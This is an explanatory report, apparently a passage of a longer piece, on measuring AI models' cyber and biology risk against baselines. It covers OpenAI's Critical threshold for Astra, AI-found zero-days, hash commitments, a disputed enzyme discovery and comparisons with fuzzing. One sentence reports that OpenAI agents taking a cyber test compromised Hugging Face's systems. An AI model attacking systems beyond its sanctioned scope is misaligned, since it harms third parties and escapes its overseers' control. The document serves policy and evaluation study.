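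The exclusion applies only to information, which limits its importance for computer security. It would probably cover a description of a well-known attack. It would not obviously cover a model breaking into a network unaided, even if every technique the model used were in a textbook, because the model is acting rather than providing information. The exclusion matters more in biology, at least while people still have to do the laboratory work themselves, because much of a chatbot's help there is information.

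The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. It covers risks such as significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve, and OpenAI repeats this language in its framework. "Lowering" and "increasing" imply a comparison, but the code gives no reference year or list of tools to compare against, so signatories have to supply their own.

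OpenAI divides each risk into tiers. In its lowest cyber tier, a model gives help equivalent to publicly available resources, or assists attacks that use known methods. In the middle tier, it gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing obstacles to larger operations. The highest tier reuses the Critical threshold from OpenAI's own policy, which does not explicitly compare the model with public resources. For biology and chemistry, the middle tier compares the model with the tools available in 2021.

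The AI Act also uses a reference point that changes over time. It ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As those models improve, an ability that once counted as high-impact could stop counting. However, the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power has high-impact capabilities.

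### The decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that later solved AISI's harder cyber range.

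A model reaches OpenAI's threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws and build working exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out "novel strategies" for attacking a well-protected target from start to finish. Neither condition requires a comparison with fuzzers, static analysis or people. "Novel" suggests a new method, but OpenAI does not define what the strategies must differ from.

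Most of the supporting evidence compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, the public test of exploit development, but warns that some of the old flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In another internal test, made up almost entirely of zero-days, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

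The most direct evidence came from long tests against a browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. OpenAI's security experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the search. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools such as debuggers, and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. It broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

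Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on token budgets, got more mixed results. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's solutions involved serious zero-days. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own tests are good evidence that Astra could break two well-protected systems, but the claim that it could break "many" relies more on judgement.

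None of these tests shows whether the experts who were watching could have found the same flaws in the same time. OpenAI already had skilled people, chosen targets and standard tools, so it was close to having a tool-assisted human control. It could have created one by having a second team of experts work on the same two targets for the same number of hours without the model. OpenAI makes similar comparisons in biology, where the same system card sets several thresholds by PhD scientists' scores and uses conventional software as a reference in others.

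OpenAI wanted to prevent Astra from attacking other people's systems on its own initiative and to prevent criminals from misusing it. The missing comparison hardly matters for the first danger. Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A model that might do this needs containment whether or not a human hacker could have done the same. The comparison does matter for misuse, where what potential attackers could already do is central.

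OpenAI's general definition of Critical seems to call for a comparison with existing threats. Critical abilities present a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent", whereas High abilities significantly increase existing risks. Astra met the specific conditions for cybersecurity, but skilled teams had broken into hardened browsers before, and OpenAI published no argument that automating this work is different in kind. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it.

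### How the answer changes the response

OpenAI released Astra widely but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, whom Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes as trusted. How much such a restriction achieves depends on the comparison that OpenAI did not make.

If skilled people with existing tools could have found the same flaws, a hostile state may have found some of them years ago, and keeping the model from the public will not remove that knowledge. The urgent work is then to fix the flaws and look for signs that someone has already used them. Google applies similar reasoning to rival models when it says that tighter security has limited benefit if the public can already use an equivalent model with weaker protection. Both arguments have limits. People who could have found a flaw may not have done so, and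 restricting the model can still keep the flaw from attackers who lack the skill to find it themselves.

If no one could have found the flaws without AI, restricting the model can give maintainers time to fix them, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing. This works only if they fix the flaws before the ability to find them spreads. That time may be short, since less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that Astra could also find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance. In November, maintainers were still working through the backlog of Glasswing findings.

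Security also matters more when a model can do something no other model can, because stealing or openly releasing the weights would immediately end the developer's lead, and an open release would end it permanently. A developer that believes it has such a model therefore has a much stronger reason to keep the weights private than one whose model a dozen others can match.

A model may instead make an existing attack cheaper. For example, an attack that would earn a criminal $20,000 isn't worthwhile if it requires a specialist who charges $50,000. If a model cuts the cost to $2,000, the attack becomes worthwhile for any gang that can afford a subscription, even though specialists could already carry it out. An intelligence agency that could easily afford the $50,000 gains much less. The response then has to address the new attackers, which might mean identity checks and limits for risky accounts,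 or automatic updates for small organisations that were previously not worth attacking.

Company policies already follow this logic in biology. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends protections that would stop individuals and small teams, including precautions against opportunistic theft of the model weights. For novel weapons, whose likely users are well funded, it recommends protections that would probably have to withstand much more capable thieves. Google recommends less than the highest level of security for models that reach its chemical and biological threshold, because the people who would gain most from such a model have modest resources and are unlikely to be able to steal one from Google.

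Restricting general-purpose models may not reduce a risk even when the marginal risk is high, as it is with non-consensual sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the models used to make these images can run on a phone or laptop, which makes it infeasible to keep them out of circulation. They suggested acting against versions made specifically for this purpose and against the distribution of the images.

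One flaw can call for several of these responses, because a state agency might have found it by hand, a criminal gang might need a cheap model to find it, and an amateur might fail even with the model.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

All of this assumes a fixed baseline. If companies compare each new model with the models already on sale, every release may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe attack is 1%, and a rule permits any release that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. Ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the yearly chance to about 2.6%, without anyone having approved an increase of that size.

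Competition makes the problem worse, because one company's weak protections become part of the next company's baseline and give it a reason to relax its own. OpenAI's framework says the company may lower its protections if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk addresses the problem directly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it. Remaining more protective than the rival is a weaker condition, because being safer than the least careful developer doesn't guarantee safety.

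Companies have a serious argument for considering what others have released. If an equally capable model is already available with few protections, withholding a second one denies people its benefits and may prevent little harm. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable absolute level, whatever other companies did. It now argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened.

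The most direct way to keep a baseline from moving is to fix it to a date. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biology, and Anthropic uses the AI models available in 2023 for novel weapons. Google's baseline, a world without generative AI, has a similar effect. With any of these, evaluators measure the tenth model from the same starting point as the first, so ten small improvements count as one large one.

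A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as it ages. To recreate the tools of 2021, trial organisers would have to keep the control arm away from AI answers in search engines and web pages written with AI. To recreate those of 2023, they would need models that companies may have withdrawn. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the regular retirement of closed models was already making research hard to reproduce. Defences change too, so an attack that worked in 2021 may fail against software that AI has since helped to repair. Eventually every new model may exceed the old baseline by a wide margin. The comparison would still show that protections are necessary, but it would no longer help anyone choose between two models.

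An absolute threshold, like the one OpenAI used for Astra, avoids these difficulties because it has no baseline that could shift, but it can't show how much a restriction would achieve. Another option is a minimum set of protections that a company keeps regardless of what its rivals do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has committed to keep at least its existing protections, including automatic filters, access controls and security for the weights, for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. Such a minimum limits how far one company's protections can weaken, but it doesn't limit the number of capable models in the world.

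Somebody has to add up the risk from all developers' models. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to cover all the models it has deployed, which is better than judging each release alone, but no company can do this for the whole industry. Evaluators could at least report how every model compares with what was available on a fixed date and with what is available today. The comparison with today would help a company judge what its own release would change. A government can set rules for every developer at once, so it has far less reason to accept any developer's weak protections as given, and the comparison with a fixed date would show it how much the total risk has changed.

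## Checking whether a finding was already known

A comparison with any baseline means little if the model only repeated an existing answer. The answer may have been in its training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may have found the answer in published work during the test. Or the people running the test may have known the answer and revealed it through how they worded the task or where they told the model to search.

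Anyone patient enough can search the published literature, but unpublished work is much harder to rule out because a dissertation draft or a private bug report won't appear in any search. This difficulty arose in 2026 with both the software flaws that Anthropic found with Mythos Preview and a biological discovery that a researcher in Copenhagen says he had already made.

### Why Anthropic turned to zero-days

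Old flaws are convenient for testing because evaluators already have the right answers, but those answers may also be in the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws. In a few cases, it referred to other people's published walkthroughs. A success rate on such flaws may therefore reflect both skill and memory, and evaluators can't tell from the rate how much each contributed.

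They argue that a model's discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine" because nobody knew the flaw existed, so nobody could have written about it and it can't have been in the training data. Their set-up also blocked other ways of getting the answer. The model had no internet connection, and staff essentially asked it to find a security flaw. For almost all the flaws, nobody intervened after that.

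Testing a model on previously unknown flaws is a good way to guard against memorised solutions. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench applies the same idea to known flaws by using ones that became public after Astra's training data ended. These tests are easier to score, but they work only if the developer knows exactly when the training data ends.

Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. The researchers accept that the model might have remembered something about these flaws, but they doubt it, because its exploits for unknown flaws were about as sophisticated. Outsiders could not check that comparison in April because most of the exploits for unknown flaws were still secret.

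### What a zero-day leaves open

The argument needs a strict definition of a zero-day. Carlini and colleagues define it strictly, as a bug that was not previously known to exist. Anthropic's launch announcement for Project Glasswing defines it more loosely, as a flaw the software's developers did not know about. Suppose a user describes a strange crash on a forum the developers never read. The flaw behind it meets the looser definition, but the description could still end up in a model's training data. Evaluators can usually check only the looser definition, because they can ask the developers but not everyone else.

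Someone may have reported the flaw years ago as an ordinary bug that was never fixed, and the developers may not remember the report. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. It counts a finding as a true positive if an outside security firm confirms that the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. The firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November, but this figure measures accuracy and is little evidence of novelty. Maintainers are more likely than the firms to recognise an old report, and they had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports they had received.

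A new entry in a public catalogue is also imperfect evidence. Published flaws usually get a CVE number, a standard identifier, but the dashboard lists two CVE numbers each for some findings, including one in FreeRDP and one in wolfSSL. Counting CVE numbers would therefore overstate the number of separate findings.

A new flaw can closely resemble an old one because programmers copy code between projects and repeat each other's mistakes. Carlini and colleagues give language models' "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" as one reason the models succeed. This is a legitimate way to find flaws, and human auditors use it too. But a model that relies on resemblance may do worse on software unlike anything in its training data, and an older tool that searches for known patterns might have caught the same flaw.

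If an intelligence agency has kept a flaw secret for years, finding it is still a fair test of the model's skill, because the agency's files were not in the training data. But the flaw isn't new to the world, and the model gives that agency nothing it lacked. Rediscovery rates, which measure how often separate searchers find the same flaw, are a rough guide to how often flaws are already known in secret.

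Even if a flaw passes all these checks, other methods might also have found it. Every unknown flaw that a fuzzer finds is "genuine" in Carlini and colleagues' sense, because a fuzzer doesn't memorize bug reports.

### Proving a date with a hash

The fingerprints that Anthropic published in April are cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make two files with the same string. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the string from April. If the two match, the file already existed in April and hasn't changed since.

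A match proves nothing else. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes don't show what the files contain, and that the files could even be empty. A file that contains a report may describe a trivial flaw, or one that someone else had already reported. A reader also can't tell from the hash whether a model or a person found the flaw, or how many attempts failed first.

The date also needs to be verifiable by someone outside the company. Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger of newer hashes, each with a "date committed" that comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the day the hash became public, which an independently archived copy of the page can establish. A gap of a few weeks could decide a dispute over who was first.

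A company could also publish hashes for hundreds of doubtful reports and later reveal only the good ones. To guard against this, Anthropic's ledger keeps the hash and date of any entry the company withdraws and marks it as withdrawn, so readers will eventually be able to count the withdrawals. The ledger held 7,349 entries on 2 November.

### What happened to the April commitments

Carlini and colleagues published hashes for 15 files in April. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the file once they finished disclosure, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the affected developers. For a flaw reported on launch day, the deadline was 20 August. On 17 July, their post still showed only the hashes, and its one recorded edit changed the author list.

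Some of the flaws have probably become public anyway. The table compares the April files with the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard.

| Files committed in April | Number of files | Similar flaws among the dashboard's CVE entries, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits for web browsers | 2 | None |
| Flaw in a virtual machine monitor, which keeps cloud customers' systems apart | 1 | One in Firecracker |
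| Reports and exploits for gaining extra privileges on a computer | 6 | Flaws in FreeBSD and Linux |
| Lock-screen bypass on a smartphone | 1 | None |
| Remote attack that crashes an operating system | 1 | None |
| Flaws in cryptography libraries | 3 | Several in Botan and wolfSSL |
| Logic error in the Linux kernel | 1 | None |

The dashboard covers only open-source software, and the smartphone and operating-system attacks came from work on closed products, so the gaps are not suspicious in themselves.

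The matches are guesses based on short descriptions. In April, Carlini and colleagues said that one of the cryptography reports concerned a critical flaw, made public that morning, that let attackers bypass certificate checks. Entries for both Botan and wolfSSL fit that description. The ledger can't show which is right because it uses a longer version of the hash, so an identical file would have a different string there. Anthropic would have to publish the original files to settle this. The CVE entries are good evidence that its models have found real flaws, but they don't prove what the company had on 7 April.

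### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

Biologists have no equivalent of a software maintainer to ask whether a discovery is new. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a find in viruses that infect bacteria, which the company said Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, searched a DNA database for 21 hours, starting from one prompt that asked for interesting new reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, puts the total token use at about 210 million.

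According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of the 20 had three parts: a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had identified, a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the new system ART. Its scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules during infection, but nobody knows what ART does, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

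Anthropic said that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. 张 reports that the agent that spotted them compared them with known families and searched the literature before passing them to people for review. Such a search can show that nobody had published the finding, but someone may still have made it without publishing.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). He had used Claude extensively during his doctorate and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these enzyme systems on a private Claude account. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), which relays a New York Times interview, reports that he suspected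 his work had contributed to the discovery.

*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, CNN, 8 October 2026) quotes Mestre as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that existing knowledge and human direction had played a much larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implied.

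Anthropic replied in the New York Times report, republished by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. If both statements are true, Mestre's private account was not the source. Neither statement addresses his other point, about how much the company's scientists already knew and how far they guided the search.

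Anthropic gave more detail in a preprint posted on 11 October, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues). The preprint cites session transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA directly and recognises the unusual repeats. It also traces this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence is fairly strong that nobody pointed the agent to the repeats during that session, and it offers an explanation of how the model could have noticed them without having read about them. It can't rule out that something in the training data made the model more likely to look there.

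People chose where to search. Yoon and colleagues explain that bacterial reverse transcriptases often work with a partner protein and with RNA encoded nearby. The team therefore had a good idea that the DNA around these enzymes was worth searching, but this is far from knowing about this particular pattern. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said that such systems are good at "grunt work" under expert direction and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are experienced molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre, at King's College London, gave the agents more credit because one of them took a broad instruction and used its own judgement about what mattered.

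The two groups could also have found the pattern independently, since both were studying the same family of enzymes and anyone who looks at the right stretch of DNA can see the repeats. In that case, Mestre found it first, although Anthropic announced it first, and both could be right about how they found it.

Later laboratory work has strengthened the finding but doesn't settle who made it first, because it only tested whether the predicted enzymes work. In November, Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026) reported that Ginkgo Cloud Lab had tested the enzymes and found several active. The experiment cost $14,000 at catalogue prices. The blog's author works with the Ginkgo team and was promoting its service.

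If Mestre is right, ART was already known when Claude reported it, and finding it was within his team's reach. But his team is a poor example of what people can do without AI, because he had used Claude throughout his doctorate. It would help to know how much of the pattern he had noticed before he discussed it with a model. Anthropic's claim about speed could hold either way. 张 reports Anthropic's hope that searches like this one could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours, which would be useful even if every finding were a rediscovery.

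### Records that could settle the dispute

Mestre would first have to show what he knew and when. The dates on his own files would be weak evidence because anyone can change them, but copies held by his university or emails to colleagues would be harder to dispute. Anthropic's servers should also have logged when he uploaded the drafts. If he had published a hash of a draft at the time, he could now release the file to prove that the draft existed by then, without having shown competitors unfinished work.

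To test whether Mestre's work reached Mythos 5, an investigator could search the model's training data for distinctive passages from his drafts. The investigator would need a list of the training data, its cutoff date, and the data settings on Mestre's account. An independent auditor should ideally do this, since Mestre has good reason not to give Anthropic unpublished work, and Anthropic is unlikely to show him its training data. The auditor could also check access logs to see whether any employee had opened his conversations.

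The exact prompt, its earlier versions, records of previous searches of the same data, and the transcripts of all 950 agents would show any further human guidance. If the team had run five searches and rewritten the prompt after each one, the last search would still have started from a single prompt, but the scientists would have done much more than set a general direction.

Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything about these enzymes. If that model found ART from the same prompt and database, his uploads were not needed to find it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model might be less capable.

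Evaluators of computer-security models could keep the same records by saving every prompt and transcript from the start. Before accepting a flaw as new, they could also ask maintainers to search their private bug trackers. An auditor with all of these records can check for prior knowledge without relying on the developer's choice of which successful runs to publish.

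## Would more fuzzing have found the same flaws?

Fuzzing is the first older tool to consider that might also have found the flaws AI models report, because people have run fuzzers on popular open-source software for years and computing time is cheap. A fuzzer may miss a flaw because nobody ran it on the right code, because it had almost no chance of producing the right input however long it ran, or because it stopped too soon. More computing time helps only in the last case.

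### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they use a record of which code has run to choose what to try next. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe the main parts of the process:

1. An engineer writes a harness and adds code that records which parts of the program run.
2. The fuzzer starts from a seed corpus, a set of sample inputs such as small, valid image files.
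3. It picks one of these inputs and mutates it, for example by changing or deleting a few bytes at random.
4. It runs the program on the result. With a fast program, it can do this more than 1,000 times a second.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and will later mutate it in turn.
6. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that somebody can look for the cause.

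A fuzzer can need far fewer tries if it keeps the inputs that reach new code. Suppose an image viewer accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes. Random guessing would produce those bytes about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the viewer checks one byte at a time and moves on to new code after each correct one, the fuzzer can keep every partial success and needs only about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all. If the viewer compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct guess reaches no new code, and the odds are again one in 4.3 billion. Some fuzzers get around this by also recording how close a comparison came to succeeding.

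Many security flaws corrupt memory without immediately crashing the program. Engineers therefore add sanitizers, which *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes as extra checks inserted into the program to expose bugs. Each sanitizer detects only certain kinds of error, so a fuzzer can trigger a flaw and report nothing because the engineer chose the wrong sanitizer.

The harness matters even more, because no amount of computing will expose a flaw in code that the harness cannot reach. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mature text-conversion library. The existing harness tested the standard version of a function but never called another version, which contained the flaw. The AI system wrote a new harness and confirmed the flaw within 12 minutes. A human engineer could have written that harness too, and an ordinary fuzzer might then have found the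 flaw. The AI system's main contribution was to pick out a function that nobody had thought to fuzz.

### Reaching a line without triggering its flaw

Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw that Mythos Preview later found, so the harness does not explain this case. The tests missed the flaw because they never ran the line with the values that make it fail.

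In an invented example, a line of code divides one number by another and fails only when the second number is zero. If that number can take 4.3 billion values and the fuzzer produces them all equally often, a fuzzer that runs the line five million times has about a 0.12% chance of trying a zero. A person who reads the line can see the problem at once.

Coverage guidance doesn't help much here. A fuzzer saves the first input that reaches the line, but it usually discards later inputs that take the same path, even if their values come closer to causing a failure. Some fuzzers also keep an input that runs the same code more times than before, but the number of runs is a poor guide to whether the values are getting closer to causing a failure. A program can therefore be full of flaws even when a coverage report marks every line as tested.

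A fuzzer could also make five million visits to the line in under an hour and a half, if it ran 1,000 inputs a second and each reached the line once. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say which tools made the visits or how much their inputs varied. The figure is good evidence that the existing tests were poorly suited to finding this flaw, but weaker evidence about whether a fuzzing specialist could have found it with a better harness or different starting files.

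### What more machines can buy

The simplest way to improve a fuzzing campaign is to rent more machines. Böhme and Falk studied how much this helps by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines lets a fuzzer find the same flaws in half the time, but each additional flaw found in the same time multiplies the number of machines needed.

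Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fuzzer running on 100 machines finds 10 flaws in a day, and that finding each additional flaw in a day requires twice as many machines. With 200 machines, the fuzzer would find the original 10 flaws in half a day, or 11 in a full day. It would need 400 machines to find 12 in a day and 102,400 to find 20.

The number of inputs needed per new flaw rises this way because the easy flaws turn up first. In the simplest version of Böhme and Falk's model, each random input has a small probability p of triggering a given flaw. The chance of having found that flaw after n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and adding up these chances for all the flaws gives the expected number found. A flaw that one input in a million triggers will probably turn up within a few million inputs. If the next flaw is triggered by one input in ten million, and another by one in a hundred million,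 each takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by recording when each discovery happened on their own hardware and dividing the times by the number of machines. A flaw found after eight hours on one machine counted as found after one hour on eight machines. Their result that more machines find the same flaws faster therefore follows almost directly from their method. The exponential cost comes from a real measurement of how discoveries became rarer over time. They also assumed that machines share their progress instantly, so real campaigns would do somewhat worse.

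Not every program follows this pattern. With Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than the equivalent of eight. With libxml2, which reads a common data format, progress unexpectedly sped up during a three-month run. A short campaign can therefore make it seem that a fuzzer has less left to find than it does.

The cost law is reassuring about heavily fuzzed software only if attackers use the same method. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs a fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker with the same fuzzer and twice as many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another in a month. An attacker with a better harness, a different kind of fuzzer or an AI model that reads code would have different odds of finding each flaw, and might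 easily find flaws that the old fuzzer would find extremely rarely.

### Team Atlanta's test

*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether more computing would have been enough. The researchers belong to Team Atlanta, a group led from the Georgia Institute of Technology that had built an AI system for finding flaws and won a US government competition in 2025. They assembled 54 flaws in 22 Java projects. Nineteen came from public vulnerability records, 20 came from the competition, and the researchers planted the other 15. A fuzzer could reach the flaws through 53 harnesses.

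Jazzer, a leading fuzzer for Java, first ran on three processor cores for 12 hours per harness and triggered 8 of the 54 flaws. It then ran on 50 cores for 24 hours per harness, about 33 times as much computing. It reached the faulty code for three more flaws but still triggered only 8.

The researchers also added AI agents to Jazzer, in a system called Gondar. It first lists risky operations in the program, such as opening a file or running a system command. One agent then reads the code leading to each operation and writes inputs meant to reach it. Another tries to modify the inputs that reach an operation so that they trigger a flaw. Jazzer runs throughout, mutating the agents' inputs and passing its own discoveries back to them. In the table, a flaw counts as triggered if the fuzzer's checks detected it.

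| Set-up | Flaws reached | Flaws triggered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 26 | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 29 | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer, steered towards the known location of each flaw | 27 | 12 | $98 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 36 | 26 | $208 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 42 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 41 | $3,051 |

Few published experiments come so close to comparing AI with older tools on the same budget. For about $3,000, more fuzzing added nothing, while AI agents raised the total from 8 flaws to 41. The models don't have to be expensive, since GLM-5, whose weights are public, helped Gondar trigger 35 flaws for $392.

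In the larger Jazzer run, fuzzers reached the faulty operation without triggering the flaw for 21 of the 54 flaws, as also happened with FFmpeg. Fleischer and colleagues attributed 18 of these failures to complicated conditions that random mutation was unlikely to meet. Extra hours also added little coverage. According to Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, half the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

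But the experiment compares AI only with more fuzzing, not with better fuzzing by people. Gondar triggered 35 of the 46 flaws that Jazzer missed, and 27 of those 35 needed inputs in a demanding format, such as a valid archive or XML file. Engineers can handle such formats without AI by collecting better sample files or by writing a grammar, a set of rules from which a fuzzer can generate valid inputs. $3,000 would pay a specialist to spend a couple of days doing this for only a few of the 22 projects. Nobody knows how many of the 27 flaws this work would have exposed.

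The paper's conference reviewers objected that it compared Gondar only with Jazzer. The researchers included a version of Jazzer that steered towards each flaw, but both versions generate inputs in much the same way. Gondar also received a hint, since its user specifies the type of flaw to look for. The same group designed Gondar and assembled the test, so a trial on flaws chosen by someone else would be more convincing.

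Java is hard to fuzz. Jazzer takes its basic design from fuzzers for C, where the typical flaw corrupts memory and many malformed inputs can cause a crash. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's launch results were memory errors, which occur in the kind of software where fuzzing has worked best. Team Atlanta's result may therefore not apply to them.

### Big Sleep and what a failed search rules out

In an early example from outside a benchmark, Google Project Zero (2024) announced in November 2024 that an AI agent, Big Sleep, had found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine written in C. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for any remaining related problems. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

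The team then asked why fuzzers hadn't found the flaw first, and the main reason was how the fuzzers were set up. Google's OSS-Fuzz service used a harness built without the feature that contained the flaw. A second harness contained an older version of the code, which didn't have the flaw. A third set-up, which few people seemed to use, could have reached the flaw. SQLite's years of fuzzing were therefore no evidence that this flaw was hard to find.

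Google Project Zero then fuzzed a version of the program that did include the feature. The team checked that the starting inputs contained the relevant keywords, then ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 CPU-hours (equivalent to one processor core running for 150 hours) and found nothing. Adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary didn't help much, and the team concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to the one that caused the crash. The researchers already knew about the flaw and were helping the fuzzer towards it, so AFL's failure is stronger evidence than a failure without that help would have been.

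Still, 150 CPU-hours is a short search. If the fuzzer would find the flaw at a constant average rate of r times per CPU-hour, the chance of finding nothing in t CPU-hours is e^(−rt). This chance falls to 5% when rt is about 3, which for 150 CPU-hours means a rate of about one find per 50 CPU-hours. At 95% confidence, the failed search rules out only higher rates. If the true rate were one find per 500 CPU-hours, a search of this length would miss the flaw 74% of the time.

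The whole search would have cost less than $8 at the cloud price that Fleischer and colleagues used, about five cents per CPU-hour. Böhme and Falk report that Google was fuzzing its own and open-source software on more than 25,000 machines. Even with one core each, those machines could have repeated the search in 22 seconds. An engineer would have to spend about $7,700 to rule out a rate higher than one find per 50,000 CPU-hours.

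The same calculation gives a rough idea of what other failures mean:

- **FFmpeg.** If every visit to the faulty line had been an independent random try, five million failures would rule out only a chance of more than about one in 1.7 million per visit.
- **One of Team Atlanta's flaws.** The larger run spent 1,200 CPU-hours on each harness, so missing a flaw rules out rates above one find per 400 CPU-hours.
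- **All 46 flaws that Jazzer missed.** If they shared the same rate, the combined failure would rule out anything above one find per 18,400 CPU-hours. They surely didn't, but most of them must have been well beyond the budget for Jazzer to find none.

Assuming a constant rate is a simplification. The rate can rise when a fuzzer gets past an obstacle, as may have happened with libxml2, or fall towards zero when the fuzzer keeps producing variations on the same few inputs. The calculation also applies only to the fuzzer, harness and starting inputs the researchers used.

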